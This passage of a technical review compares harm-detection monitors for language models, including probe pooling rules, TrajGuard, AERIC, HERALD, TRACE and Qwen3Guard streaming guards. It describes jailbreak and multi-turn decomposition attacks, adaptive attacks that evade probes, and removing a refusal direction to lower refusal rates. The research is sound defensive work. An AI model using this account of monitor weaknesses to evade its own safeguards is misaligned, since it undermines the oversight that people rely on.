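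Using those resources might be acceptable for training one probe, but comparing many would take far more. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs, and the best had a weighted error of 2.53%. That design was trained only on short prompts, but AlphaEvolve had used some long ones to choose between designs, so its 4.76% miss rate on long attacks may be slightly too low.

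The differences among the best probes are too small to show which one is best. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the rolling attention probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and both linear probes every time.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Flash judges the prompts in between.

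To find good thresholds, the researchers sort the prompts by probe score and start with Flash classifying all of them. They then reassign prompts to the probe, working inward from both ends of the list. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that Flash gets wrong.

At the best setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. In the paper's main results, 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. Either way, most prompts need only the probe, which costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

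The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also drew their curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting, but it could still make the best point look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate" of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt to get past the defence. The rewritten stories are a fairly weak adaptive attack, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced each in a single attempt. In earlier experiments, giving the attacking model feedback over ten turns worked no better than repeating the first attempt. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the success rate from 20% to 26%.

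### Different rules for different texts

A rule that works well for finding a short request in a long prompt can do badly when the evidence is spread throughout the text. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes interactions, such as conversations about medical treatment. Attention weighting, the mean, and a version of attention weighting in which the token scores set the weights did best. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close on only the medical-dialogue dataset. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, while the medical dialogues may contain specific words that show whether the stakes are high.

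In other tasks, strong local signals are more useful than an average over the whole text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tries to detect false statements in model answers, found that max pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison for harmful exchanges. It argues that existing probes rely on a few high-scoring tokens and so raise false alarms when a harmless conversation contains sensitive technical terms. Windows may not prevent these false alarms if the probe uses attention weighting inside them. In the worked example, setting m_t equal to z_t within each ten-token window would give the harmless text a score of +4.9, almost as high as the plain maximum.

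One alternative averages token scores over 16-token windows and trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest window scores. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless examples. During generation, a moving average with α = 0.1 smooths the window scores.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of biology exchanges. The measure is the version of AUROC that focuses on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Random guessing would score about 2%.

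| Rule | Attacks against everyday conversations | Harmful against harmless biology conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 93.41 | 19.58 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 96.00 | 68.29 |

Rolling attention did well when the harmless conversations were about other subjects, but very badly when they were also about biology. Testing a probe only against everyday conversations can therefore miss a weakness on specialist ones. He and colleagues trained their own version of rolling attention, on different data and hidden states from Google's, so Google's probe might perform differently.

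The reason for the improvement is less clear. The rule does not strictly require evidence from separate places, because the 16-token windows overlap and the eight highest-scoring ones can all contain the same stray token. On chemical-weapons data with Llama, the rule scored 80.96, compared with 78.93 for the sliding-window method from Constitutional Classifiers++, and adding the penalty raised its score to 81.68. Repeated runs varied by nearly 3 points, so either gain on that model could be due to variation between runs.

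He and colleagues' method also lost its advantage on the high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where exchanges averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. With Llama, it ranked first on one of the six datasets, while weighting by token scores ranked first on three. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method still raises false alarms in long professional conversations, where technical language can keep the scores high across many windows.

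## Trajectories through layers, tokens and conversation turns

A trajectory is an ordered series of vectors or scores. Researchers who score harm use three kinds. A token trajectory runs from one generated token to the next, a layer trajectory follows a single token's hidden state through the model's layers, and a turn trajectory runs from message to message in a conversation. The argument for using each is that the whole series contains information about harm that no single point in it does.

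A trajectory could hold information that summary scores miss. For example, a text with token scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 has the same mean, maximum and last score as one with 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, although the order differs. Researchers have to compare trajectory methods with a good single-point scorer on the same data to find out whether such differences help to detect harm. This comparison is demanding for hidden states, because the last hidden state of a text may already summarise the path that led to it.

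### Following an answer token by token

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) score an answer while the model writes it. They build on their observation that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts often lie between those of harmless and openly harmful prompts, but those of the resulting answers move towards the harmful ones. The speed varies by model. On average, Llama 2's answers took more than 37 tokens to cross a threshold, while Vicuna's crossed it almost immediately.

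To set the system up, the researchers run 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model. They save hidden states from eight layers and compress each one to 64 numbers. At each layer, they then fit a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to each class. A Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the distance of a hidden state h from its centre is

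d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how widely the examples scatter in each direction. The risk at one layer is the difference between two such distances:

r = d_harmless(h) − d_harmful(h)

TrajGuard's score is positive when the hidden state is closer to the harmful region than to the other region. Because each region has its own covariance, the boundary between them can be curved. Both regions come from prompts, although TrajGuard uses them to score answers. The researchers did not use harmful answers to build the regions because many models refuse to write them.

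For each new token, TrajGuard then does the following:

1. It averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and computes r at each of the eight layers.
2. Within each layer, it averages the last eight values of r, leaving out extreme ones, and then averages the results over the layers to get r̄.
3. It updates a moving average, p_t = 0.2 r̄_t + 0.8 p_{t−1}, which starts at zero.
4. If p_t stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer and calls a judge.

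The judge is the same language model with new instructions. It reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and replies "safe" or "unsafe". If the reply is "unsafe", the answer ends there. If it is "safe", the moving average resets to zero and the model continues the answer.

Suppose hidden states were single numbers, with harmless examples centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A hidden state of 1 is 1 standard deviation from the harmless centre and 1.5 from the harmful one, so r = −0.5. A hidden state of 3 is 3 standard deviations from the harmless centre and 0.5 from the harmful one, so r = 2.5. If r̄ stays at 2.5 from the start, the moving average goes 0.5, 0.9, 1.22, 1.48, 1.68. With a threshold of 1, the third, fourth and fifth values are above the threshold, and TrajGuard calls the judge at the fifth token.

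TrajGuard is mostly a rule for combining token scores, like those in the previous section. Token order matters only because high scores have to come close together. The method does not measure whether the path rises, turns or speeds up.

### TrajGuard depends on its judge

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open models, using 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the output its top harmfulness score. The table shows average success rates as percentages.

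| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 24 | 8 | 5 |

The two guard models screened only the prompts, whereas TrajGuard and its judge could also use the answers. TrajGuard's advantage over the guard models may therefore come from the extra text. A fairer test would give the guard models the answers too, or run an ordinary probe on the same answer tokens.

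TrajGuard was tested for false alarms only on Vicuna. It added no refusals on 200 ordinary Alpaca instructions. On 250 harmless XSTest questions, Vicuna refused 37% without any defence, and TrajGuard raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 12.4 for Qwen3Guard.

These low rates are mostly due to the judge. When the researchers removed the judge and let the trajectory score block answers by itself, the added false positive rate on the harmless test prompts was 18.4%, compared with 1.0% with the judge. When they instead removed the trajectory score and called the judge every 40 tokens, the added rate was again 1.0%, but the extra time per answer rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. In this test, the trajectory score therefore cut the delay by about three-quarters but did not reduce false alarms. The researchers did not report attack success for the two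 reduced versions, so it is unclear how many attacks the score catches that regular calls to the judge would miss.

The score also triggers the judge easily, averaging 0.47 calls per question on XSTest, compared with 0.06 on Alpaca. The researchers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. But the score can cross that threshold at many points in a 128-token answer, and XSTest questions sound more dangerous than most harmless text.

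Some of TrajGuard's misses also came from the judge. Attacks that write the request in a cipher succeeded 10–19% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained on similar attacks, the success rate fell to 4–10%. The trajectory score hadn't changed, so it must have already flagged the additional attacks that the new judge stopped, and the original judge must have cleared them.

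The best evidence for following the score over several tokens comes from varying how long it must stay high before the judge is called. On Vicuna, calling the judge after a single high score gave an attack success rate of 2% and 8.9% additional false positives. Requiring three high scores in a row gave 5% and 1.5%, and requiring five gave 10% and 0.8%. Requiring more high scores in a row therefore reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, as a higher threshold would. Lengthening the averaging window from four to twelve tokens improved both measures, reducing attack success from 7% to 3% and additional false positives from 2.4% to 1.3%. This supports averaging over nearby tokens, but it doesn't show that the order of the scores within the window matters.

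### Forecasting harm before it appears

*AERIC* (2026) uses the token trajectory to raise an alarm before the harmful part of an answer begins. It also scores outputs, and it targets advice and dialogue that may be dangerous without using alarming words. At each token, it adds up three linear scores:

g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t

The first, f_t, predicts whether harmful content will start at the current token or within the next 16. Its training data marks where the harm starts in each answer, so if it starts at token 40, tokens 24 to 40 are labelled "yes". The second, c_t, measures signs of safe or supportive help, and lowers the total so that emotional but responsible answers don't cause alarms. The third, r_t, scores the difference between the current hidden state and a summary of the prompt's hidden states. The researchers train it by comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. A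 moving average then smooths the total, with 30% of the weight on the newest token.

They tested the ranking of finished answers on two datasets, DiaSafety and Harmful Advice, using hidden states from one layer of Qwen3-8B. The table shows the AUROC as each part is added to the score. It also shows the result for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that can check an answer token by token.

| Scorer | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
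|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Forecast and safe-help score | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three parts | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.683 | 0.822 |

The forecast is the part closest to the idea of a trajectory, but alone it did no better than the guard model on DiaSafety and much worse on Harmful Advice. The test design may partly explain this, because AUROC here is computed from the smoothed score at the end of the answer. By then any harmful content has usually begun, and under the definition above, a token after that point should get a low forecast. The large gain on Harmful Advice came from the safe-help score, which needs only the current hidden state.

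The third part makes some use of the path because it measures movement away from the prompt. Adding it raised the AUROC by about 0.015 on each dataset. This gain is small compared with the AUROCs' 95% intervals, which extend about 0.03 in each direction. However, comparing two scorers on the same texts is usually more precise than those intervals suggest.

Another result in *AERIC* suggests that the path adds little, since averaging the score over a longer stretch of the answer hardly changed AUROC. The researchers varied the weight on the newest token from 10% to 70%. At 70%, the last two tokens have 91% of the influence, so the smoothed score is close to a single-point score. At 10%, it takes about 22 tokens to reach the same share. AUROC on DiaSafety was 0.720 at 10% and 0.710 at 70%, and the difference on Harmful Advice was less than 0.004.

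To test early warning, the researchers instructed the models to answer harmful prompts without refusing and recorded when AERIC's score first crossed its threshold. On 320 HarmBench prompts with Qwen3-8B, AERIC flagged 64.4% of the answers within 64 tokens, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The researchers set AERIC's threshold to flag at most 10% of safe answers in a separate dataset, but used the guard models' normal settings. The test contained no harmless prompts, so a scorer that flagged everything would have done perfectly. It also had no labels for where the harm began, so an early alarm was not necessarily a successful forecast.

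The timing of AERIC's flags suggests that its score depends heavily on the prompt. It flagged 57.5% of those answers within the first eight tokens, about nine-tenths of all it flagged within 64. Few answers contain much dangerous detail that early, so a single score computed at the end of the prompt might have flagged many of the same cases. The researchers did not test such a score or train a plain harm probe on the layer that AERIC uses.

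*ForeSight* (2026) uses only the first point of a token trajectory. After the model has generated one token, a classifier takes hidden states from several layers and predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful. The label is based on the complete output, so the classifier can't predict it just by recognizing dangerous-sounding prompts. Comparing ForeSight with AERIC on the same answers would show how much the later tokens add to the prediction.

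### Predicting the next embedding

*TrajGuard* and *AERIC* both score individual tokens and then smooth the scores. The classifier in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* instead models how each token's vector leads to the next. It uses dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which fits a linear rule to data that changes over time. It follows the tokens of a single prompt and answer, not the turns of a conversation.

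A separate embedding model turns each token into a vector y_k, and the program adds further numbers computed from y_k to make a longer vector z_k. The researchers then look for the matrix A that best predicts each vector from the one before:

z_{k+1} ≈ A z_k

They fit four such matrices, one each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe answers and unsafe answers. To classify a new exchange, they measure how badly the two unsafe matrices predict its tokens, and subtract how badly the two safe ones do:

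ΔE = E_unsafe − E_safe

Each E is the square root of the sum of the squared prediction errors over the prompt and the answer. A low ΔE means the exchange moves more like the unsafe examples, so the program flags it if ΔE is below a threshold.

With one number per token, the safe rule might multiply each value by 0.5 to predict the next, and the unsafe rule might multiply it by 0.9. For a new sequence of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the unsafe rule predicts 0.9 and 0.72, an error of about 0.10. The safe rule predicts 0.5 and 0.4, an error of about 0.42. ΔE is then −0.32, and a threshold of zero would flag the text. Reversing the sequence would change the errors, so this method does use the order of the tokens.

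Its accuracy is moderate. On Aegis, a dataset of exchanges with safety labels, the best version had an F1 of 73.8% over all 12,000 test items and 77.0% on texts of at least 150 tokens. The researchers quote an F1 of 86.8% for a guard model fine-tuned on Aegis. Adding the prompt to the score raised F1 on Aegis by 1.7 points with one embedding model and lowered it by 1.0 with another.

On a second dataset, BeaverTails, F1 rose from 80.0% over all texts to 86.7% on those with at least 150 tokens. The researchers say this supports the idea that longer trajectories carry more information. However, their F1, recall and accuracy figures imply that about 55% of all the texts were unsafe, compared with about 68% of the long ones. A program that flagged every text would therefore have an F1 of about 71% on the whole set and 81% on the long texts. The classifier beats that baseline by about 9 points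 on the whole set but only about 6 on the long texts.

*Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026), by two of the same researchers, addresses the objection that modeling the order of token embeddings is unnecessary if the embeddings already differ between two kinds of text. Its answer is theoretical and includes an explanation of why features that ignore order often overlap between the two kinds. For harm, the direct test would be a classifier that uses only the average embedding of each exchange, but the experiments on Aegis and BeaverTails did not include one.

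### Following a prompt through the layers

The workshop paper *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) follows a prompt through the model's layers with a system called HERALD, which scores only prompts. At each layer, HERALD uses linear discriminant analysis to fit a harm direction v_l, then measures the cosine similarity p_l between that direction and the hidden state of the prompt's last token. A 32-layer model gives 32 numbers per prompt. On average, these numbers rose with depth for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones.

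HERALD summarises the series in seven features and passes them to a small neural network. The table shows these features for two invented prompts in a six-layer model. The projections are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for prompt A, and 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for prompt B.

| Feature | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total rise from first layer to last | 0.5 | 0.4 |
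| Curvature (average size of the change in slope) | 0 | 0.325 |
| Monotonicity (share of steps that go up) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Onset layer (first value above a threshold, here 0.25) | 4 | 6 |
| Value at onset | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A scorer that uses only the last layer gives prompts A and B the same score, 0.5. The other features show that A's score rises steadily and B's jumps at the end. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that a steady rise is typical of jailbreaks and that a late jump may be a coincidence.

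A score that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 across layers may only mean that later layers separate the training examples better. Each layer has its own direction, and Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found, using self-harm posts, that directions from distant layers can be very different. The rise therefore does not mean that the hidden state has moved along a fixed line.

The paper's theoretical argument does not settle this. Its proposition assumes that harmful prompts' projections increase with depth and concludes that their average trajectory does too. A reviewer objected that this nearly restates the observation. A more formal version in an appendix assumes instead that the Fisher ratio (the squared gap between the two classes' averages divided by the variance within them) never falls from one layer to the next. But the ratio can rise while the gap shrinks. If the gap falls from 2 to 1 and the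 variance falls from 4 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 1 to 2. The projections of harmful prompts could therefore fall even though the assumption holds.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation for jailbreaks is that they hide their purpose early and reveal it gradually. That describes the order of the words, but HERALD follows the last token, which comes after all of them. Their measurements also show the harm signal appearing earlier for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests, at layer 7.4 on average in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 14.2. If jailbreaks hid their purpose from the model's early layers, the signal would more likely appear later for them. The signal may appear earlier because early layers pick up the style of jailbreak prompts, which often contain role-play or elaborate framing.

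HERALD's directions affect the model's behaviour. Removing the direction at the layer where the trajectory rises fastest cut Llama's refusal rate on 200 jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%, while removing it at an early layer cut the rate only to 89.0%, and at a late layer to 88.0%. The directions may therefore partly represent refusal, which would fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that refusal dominates at the end of the chat template. The experiment did not include random directions as a control.

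### Does the path beat the best single layer?

HERALD's average F1 over eight prompt datasets ranged from 84.7 to 89.3, depending on the model that supplied the hidden states. The paper compares it with four guard models, Aegis Defense 2.0, MD-Judge, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 3, but labels them A to D in the main text and names them only in an appendix. It reports an average of 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, below HERALD's best, but the eight scores it lists for that model average 90.3, above HERALD's best. The other three guard models' averages match their listed scores. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, HERALD beat all four guard models with one of its four models, OLMo2-7B, scoring 98.4 against 96.9 for the best guard model.

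Some of that advantage may arise because WildJailbreak and HERALD's training set draw on a common source. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked this with 412 prompts chosen to differ from the training set in wording and tactics, and HERALD's lead over the best guard model fell from 1.5 points to 0.9.

Unlike the token studies, this one includes a proper single-point comparison. The table gives average F1 for scorers that use the same harm directions.

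| What the scorer uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers, in a small neural network | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| All layers, in a network that processes them in order | 85.7 | 85.3 | 88.9 |
| HERALD's seven features | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

HERALD beats the best single layer by 0.8 to 1.3 points. On WildJailbreak with OLMo2, the gap is 1.9 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe choosing the best layer as an advantage that a deployed system would not have, but they chose it on validation data, as most developers do. An appendix gives a larger average gap of 1.8 points for OLMo2, but it averages the single layer over seven datasets and HERALD over eight. On the seven shared datasets, the gap is 1.0 points.

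The middle rows weaken the claim further. A small network given all the projections did no better than the best single layer, and a network designed for ordered data did only 0.2 to 0.4 points better. These networks had the same information as HERALD, whose features all come from the same projections, so the improvement seems to depend on choosing the right summary by hand. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the networks had too little data to learn such summaries, which is plausible.

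Across seven sets of ordinary harmless prompts, HERALD wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% on average, but the average includes mathematics and coding questions that it never flagged. On Alpaca, the set closest to everyday requests, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%.

Other work suggests that hidden states at a single point in the model can already score harm well. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that small probes on intermediate hidden states separated harmful prompts from others with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything. This best-case figure comes from different data than HERALD's, so it can't be used to rank the two detectors. It does leave less room for trajectories to improve detection on prompts of that kind.

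Combining layers can help even if their order carries no information. Mohammad and Bayazıt gave their networks only one projection per layer. They did not test a probe on the full hidden states of all layers, such as the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, so their experiments do not compare HERALD's features with the strongest baseline that uses the same layers.

### Drift between conversation turns

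Some attackers spread a request over several messages, each of which looks acceptable by itself. A simple way to follow such a conversation is to compute an embedding e_t for each turn and measure how far it moves. Three common-sense measures are:

- Step drift: 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}), the change since the previous turn.
- Total drift: 1 − cos(e_t, e_1), the change since the first turn.
- Harm drift: s(e_t) − s(e_1), the change in a harm score s, such as the projection onto a harm direction.

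The first two measure any change of subject, while the third measures only movement towards harm. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for cooking, travel and harm, and the harm score is the last number. One user asks for a recipe, (1, 0, 0), and then about train times, (0, 1, 0). A second asks how to poison a meal and stays on that subject, at (0.6, 0, 0.8). A third starts with a recipe and moves towards poison, from (1, 0, 0) through (0.8, 0, 0.6) to (0.6, 0, 0.8).

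| Conversation | Largest step drift | Total drift | Harm drift | Harm score of last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, changes subject | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Becomes harmful gradually | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Step drift and total drift rank the harmless conversation highest. Harm drift avoids that mistake but gives the openly harmful conversation zero, because that conversation never moves. Only the ordinary harm score of the last turn gets all three right. Anyone who uses drift would therefore have to combine it with a score for the current turn and show that the combination does better than the score alone.

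The example is easy for a single-point scorer because the last turn in each harmful conversation is openly harmful. An attacker could instead ask for a list of ingredients in one message, their amounts in another and the order of the steps in a third, so that each message looks harmless on its own. Measuring drift does not help much either, since the conversation may stay on one subject with a low harm score throughout. A scorer has to read the messages together to recognise that they combine into a harmful request.

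### Scoring a conversation with written reasoning

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *TRACE*. Their "trajectory" is the transcript up to the user's latest message. They fine-tuned the chat model itself, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to score this transcript by writing a short assessment before each answer. TRACE therefore scores the conversation before the new answer exists, and judges the user's apparent intent more than the harm potential of any answer.

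In the assessment, the model first lists any of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, such as gradual escalation, a claim of authority, or splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. It then writes the best innocent explanation of the conversation and the best malicious one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. This is meant to stop it from settling on one interpretation too early. Finally, it gives a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines what it does next.

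| Score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless request | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless request | Answer |
| 3 | Conversation moving in a harmful direction | Answer within limits |
| 4 | Disguised harmful request | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

Only level 3 is defined by direction. The other levels describe what the user is asking for, so a conversation can score high without any drift.

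For training, Miah and colleagues generated 4,000 adversarial conversations with five automated attack methods. They cut each conversation at every user turn, so the model also saw the early stages of an attack, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the correct assessment for each shortened conversation. A later stage of training rewarded accurate risk scores. It penalized underestimating the risk by one level twice as much as overestimating it by one, and it penalized errors of two or more levels in either direction the most.

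The harmless training data included 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 about sensitive subjects. For each sensitive conversation, the researchers took a harmless question that sounds dangerous and wrote up to three earlier turns that gradually lead to it. These conversations are hard negatives for drift because they move towards an alarming topic but end in a question that the model should answer. A scorer that learned only to detect escalation would wrongly score them as harmful.

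The evaluation of TRACE used 120 harmful behaviours kept out of training and seven multi-turn attack methods, two of which were new to the model. On average, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against TRACE, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the best of six other defences. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate for six of the seven methods. It also properly answered 93.3% of the harmless but sensitive prompts used to test for excessive refusal.

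The result is encouraging for scorers that read the whole conversation, but some of the rival defences did so too, including a multi-turn version of Llama Guard 3 and a filter that compares a conversation's path through embedding space with a learned safe region. TRACE also differs from them in its training data and written reasoning, and the average success rates do not separate the effects of these differences. Researchers could isolate the benefit of analysing the path by training the same model on the same conversations to give only a risk score after reading the full transcript, without listing signs of escalation or judging where the conversation is heading.

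## Text classifiers and two-stage systems

TRACE has the chat model itself assess a conversation, whereas a guard model is a separate model that does this. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba with up to 8 billion parameters. One version writes its verdict in words, and the other scores every token.

### From text to a score

The version that writes its verdict, Qwen3Guard-Gen, takes in a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation. Its reply begins with "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe". A developer who wants a number can use the probabilities that the model computes just before it writes this word. With only two possible verdicts, the score is

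P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

where z_safe and z_unsafe are the model's raw outputs, or logits, for the two words. If z_unsafe is 3 and z_safe is 1, the score is σ(2), or about 0.88.

A language model computes each logit as the dot product of its final hidden state and a vector for the word. The score is therefore a linear probe on the guard model's own hidden state. Unlike with the probes in earlier sections, training adjusts the guard model's whole network as well as the final weights.

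Qwen3Guard-Stream skips the written verdict. The Qwen Team attached small output heads to the guard model's last layer, which turn each hidden state h into three probabilities:

x = LayerNorm(W₁h), y = softmax(W₂x)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". One head scores the prompt at its last token, and another scores every token of the answer.

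The score depends on the mix of training examples, whichever method a developer uses. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made the classifier more permissive about borderline texts. This is expected if scores match the frequency of labels, because doubling the safe examples halves the odds of "unsafe", so a text that scored 0.60 would then score 0.43.

The researchers used this effect to create the "controversial" label. They trained a strict and a permissive classifier on different data mixes and gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed. A service can then treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the test set. In classifying prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Gen model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's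 moderation dataset.

Qwen3Guard's published averages use whichever mode scores better on each test set, a choice a service can't make without knowing the right labels. On English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 90.0 this way. With either mode fixed, it averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard model, PolyGuard. On answers, Qwen3Guard leads even with strict mode alone, averaging 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best older model and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3.

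### Why unfinished text is harder to judge

A streaming guard is a classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it, so it has to classify the answer before seeing all of it. This is hard when harmful and harmless answers start the same way. A news report about a burglary and a guide for burglars, for example, can share a first sentence. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this missing context causes streaming guards to block sensitive but harmless answers and makes them less robust to jailbreaks.

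*From Judgment to Interference* measures how well a classifier trained on complete answers judges incomplete ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on FineHarm, their collection of 29,000 prompts with answers. They compared these classifiers with their Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to score incomplete text. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, as percentages. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

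| Classifier | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on complete answers | 6.7 | 7.7 | 92.75 |
| Trained on complete answers, tested on unfinished ones | 36.8 | 1.6 | 78.60 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 2.3 | 2.8 | 97.45 |

The poor result in the middle row comes almost entirely from false alarms. The classifier may have reacted to the topic before it was clear whether the answer would help with the request. About 37% of FineHarm's harmless answers respond to harmful prompts, so many of them probably mention the dangerous subject and then refuse. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have almost the same error rates as this classifier. However, the smaller classifiers raised fewer false alarms, so the match may be a coincidence.

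The monitor's lead over the complete-answer classifier is less convincing. That classifier scored lower with 7 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion, where its macro F1 was 98.19, so the larger version may have trained badly. At the two smaller sizes, the monitor came within 0.3 points of the classifier but did not beat it.

To train the monitor, the researchers needed a label for every token. They had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and an extra penalty links the two:

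penalty = −log(1 − c_answer + c_answer × c_token)

Here c_answer is the score for the complete answer and c_token is the highest score of any token. If c_answer is 0.9 and c_token is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If c_token rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to find at least one harmful token in every harmful answer. The penalty doesn't discourage high token scores in harmless answers, so the token labels have to do that.

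The monitor stops an answer once k tokens have crossed the threshold. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. The k tokens don't have to be close together, so a long harmless answer can accumulate enough false positives to be stopped. FineHarm's answers average only a few hundred words, so the experiments provide little evidence about this risk.

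### Finding the token where harm starts

Labelling single tokens is difficult even for people. *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls such labels expensive and subjective, because the harmfulness of a token often depends on text far away from it. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen Team derived them automatically from labels for complete answers:

1. Several language models continue the answer from each token onwards, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the results.
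2. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
3. A larger language model reads only the text up to that token and decides whether it is already unsafe.
4. The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the label of the complete answer.

The third step keeps the classifier from learning to flag text based on what usually follows it, because a harmless opening can lead to harmful continuations nearly every time.

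Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged by mistake, independently of the others, a single-token rule would flag 39% of harmless 500-token answers, and the two-token rule about 0.05%. Real errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the actual benefit is smaller.

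On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter model that scores text during generation had an average F1 of 81.1, 2.8 points below the Gen version's 83.9. The Qwen Team puts the typical loss across its tests at around two points. To test timing, annotators marked the sentence where harm began in 813 answers, and the first flagged token fell within that sentence nearly 86.0% of the time. Answers that include the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard detected about 66.8% of 569 such texts within 128 tokens. The researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so both timing figures exclude the most ambiguous cases.

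The streaming version needs much less computation than running the Gen version on all the text so far every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token answer, the Gen version would process 16,896 tokens over 32 checks if it reused none of its earlier work. The streaming version processes each token once, for a total of 1,024.

Other streaming guards make different trade-offs between speed and context. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences and releases only text it has checked. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token before release and, like the Qwen Team, derives token labels from labels for complete answers. *PGuard* trains on labelled segments. It detected unsafe answers better when it modelled the token sequence than when it classified each position separately.

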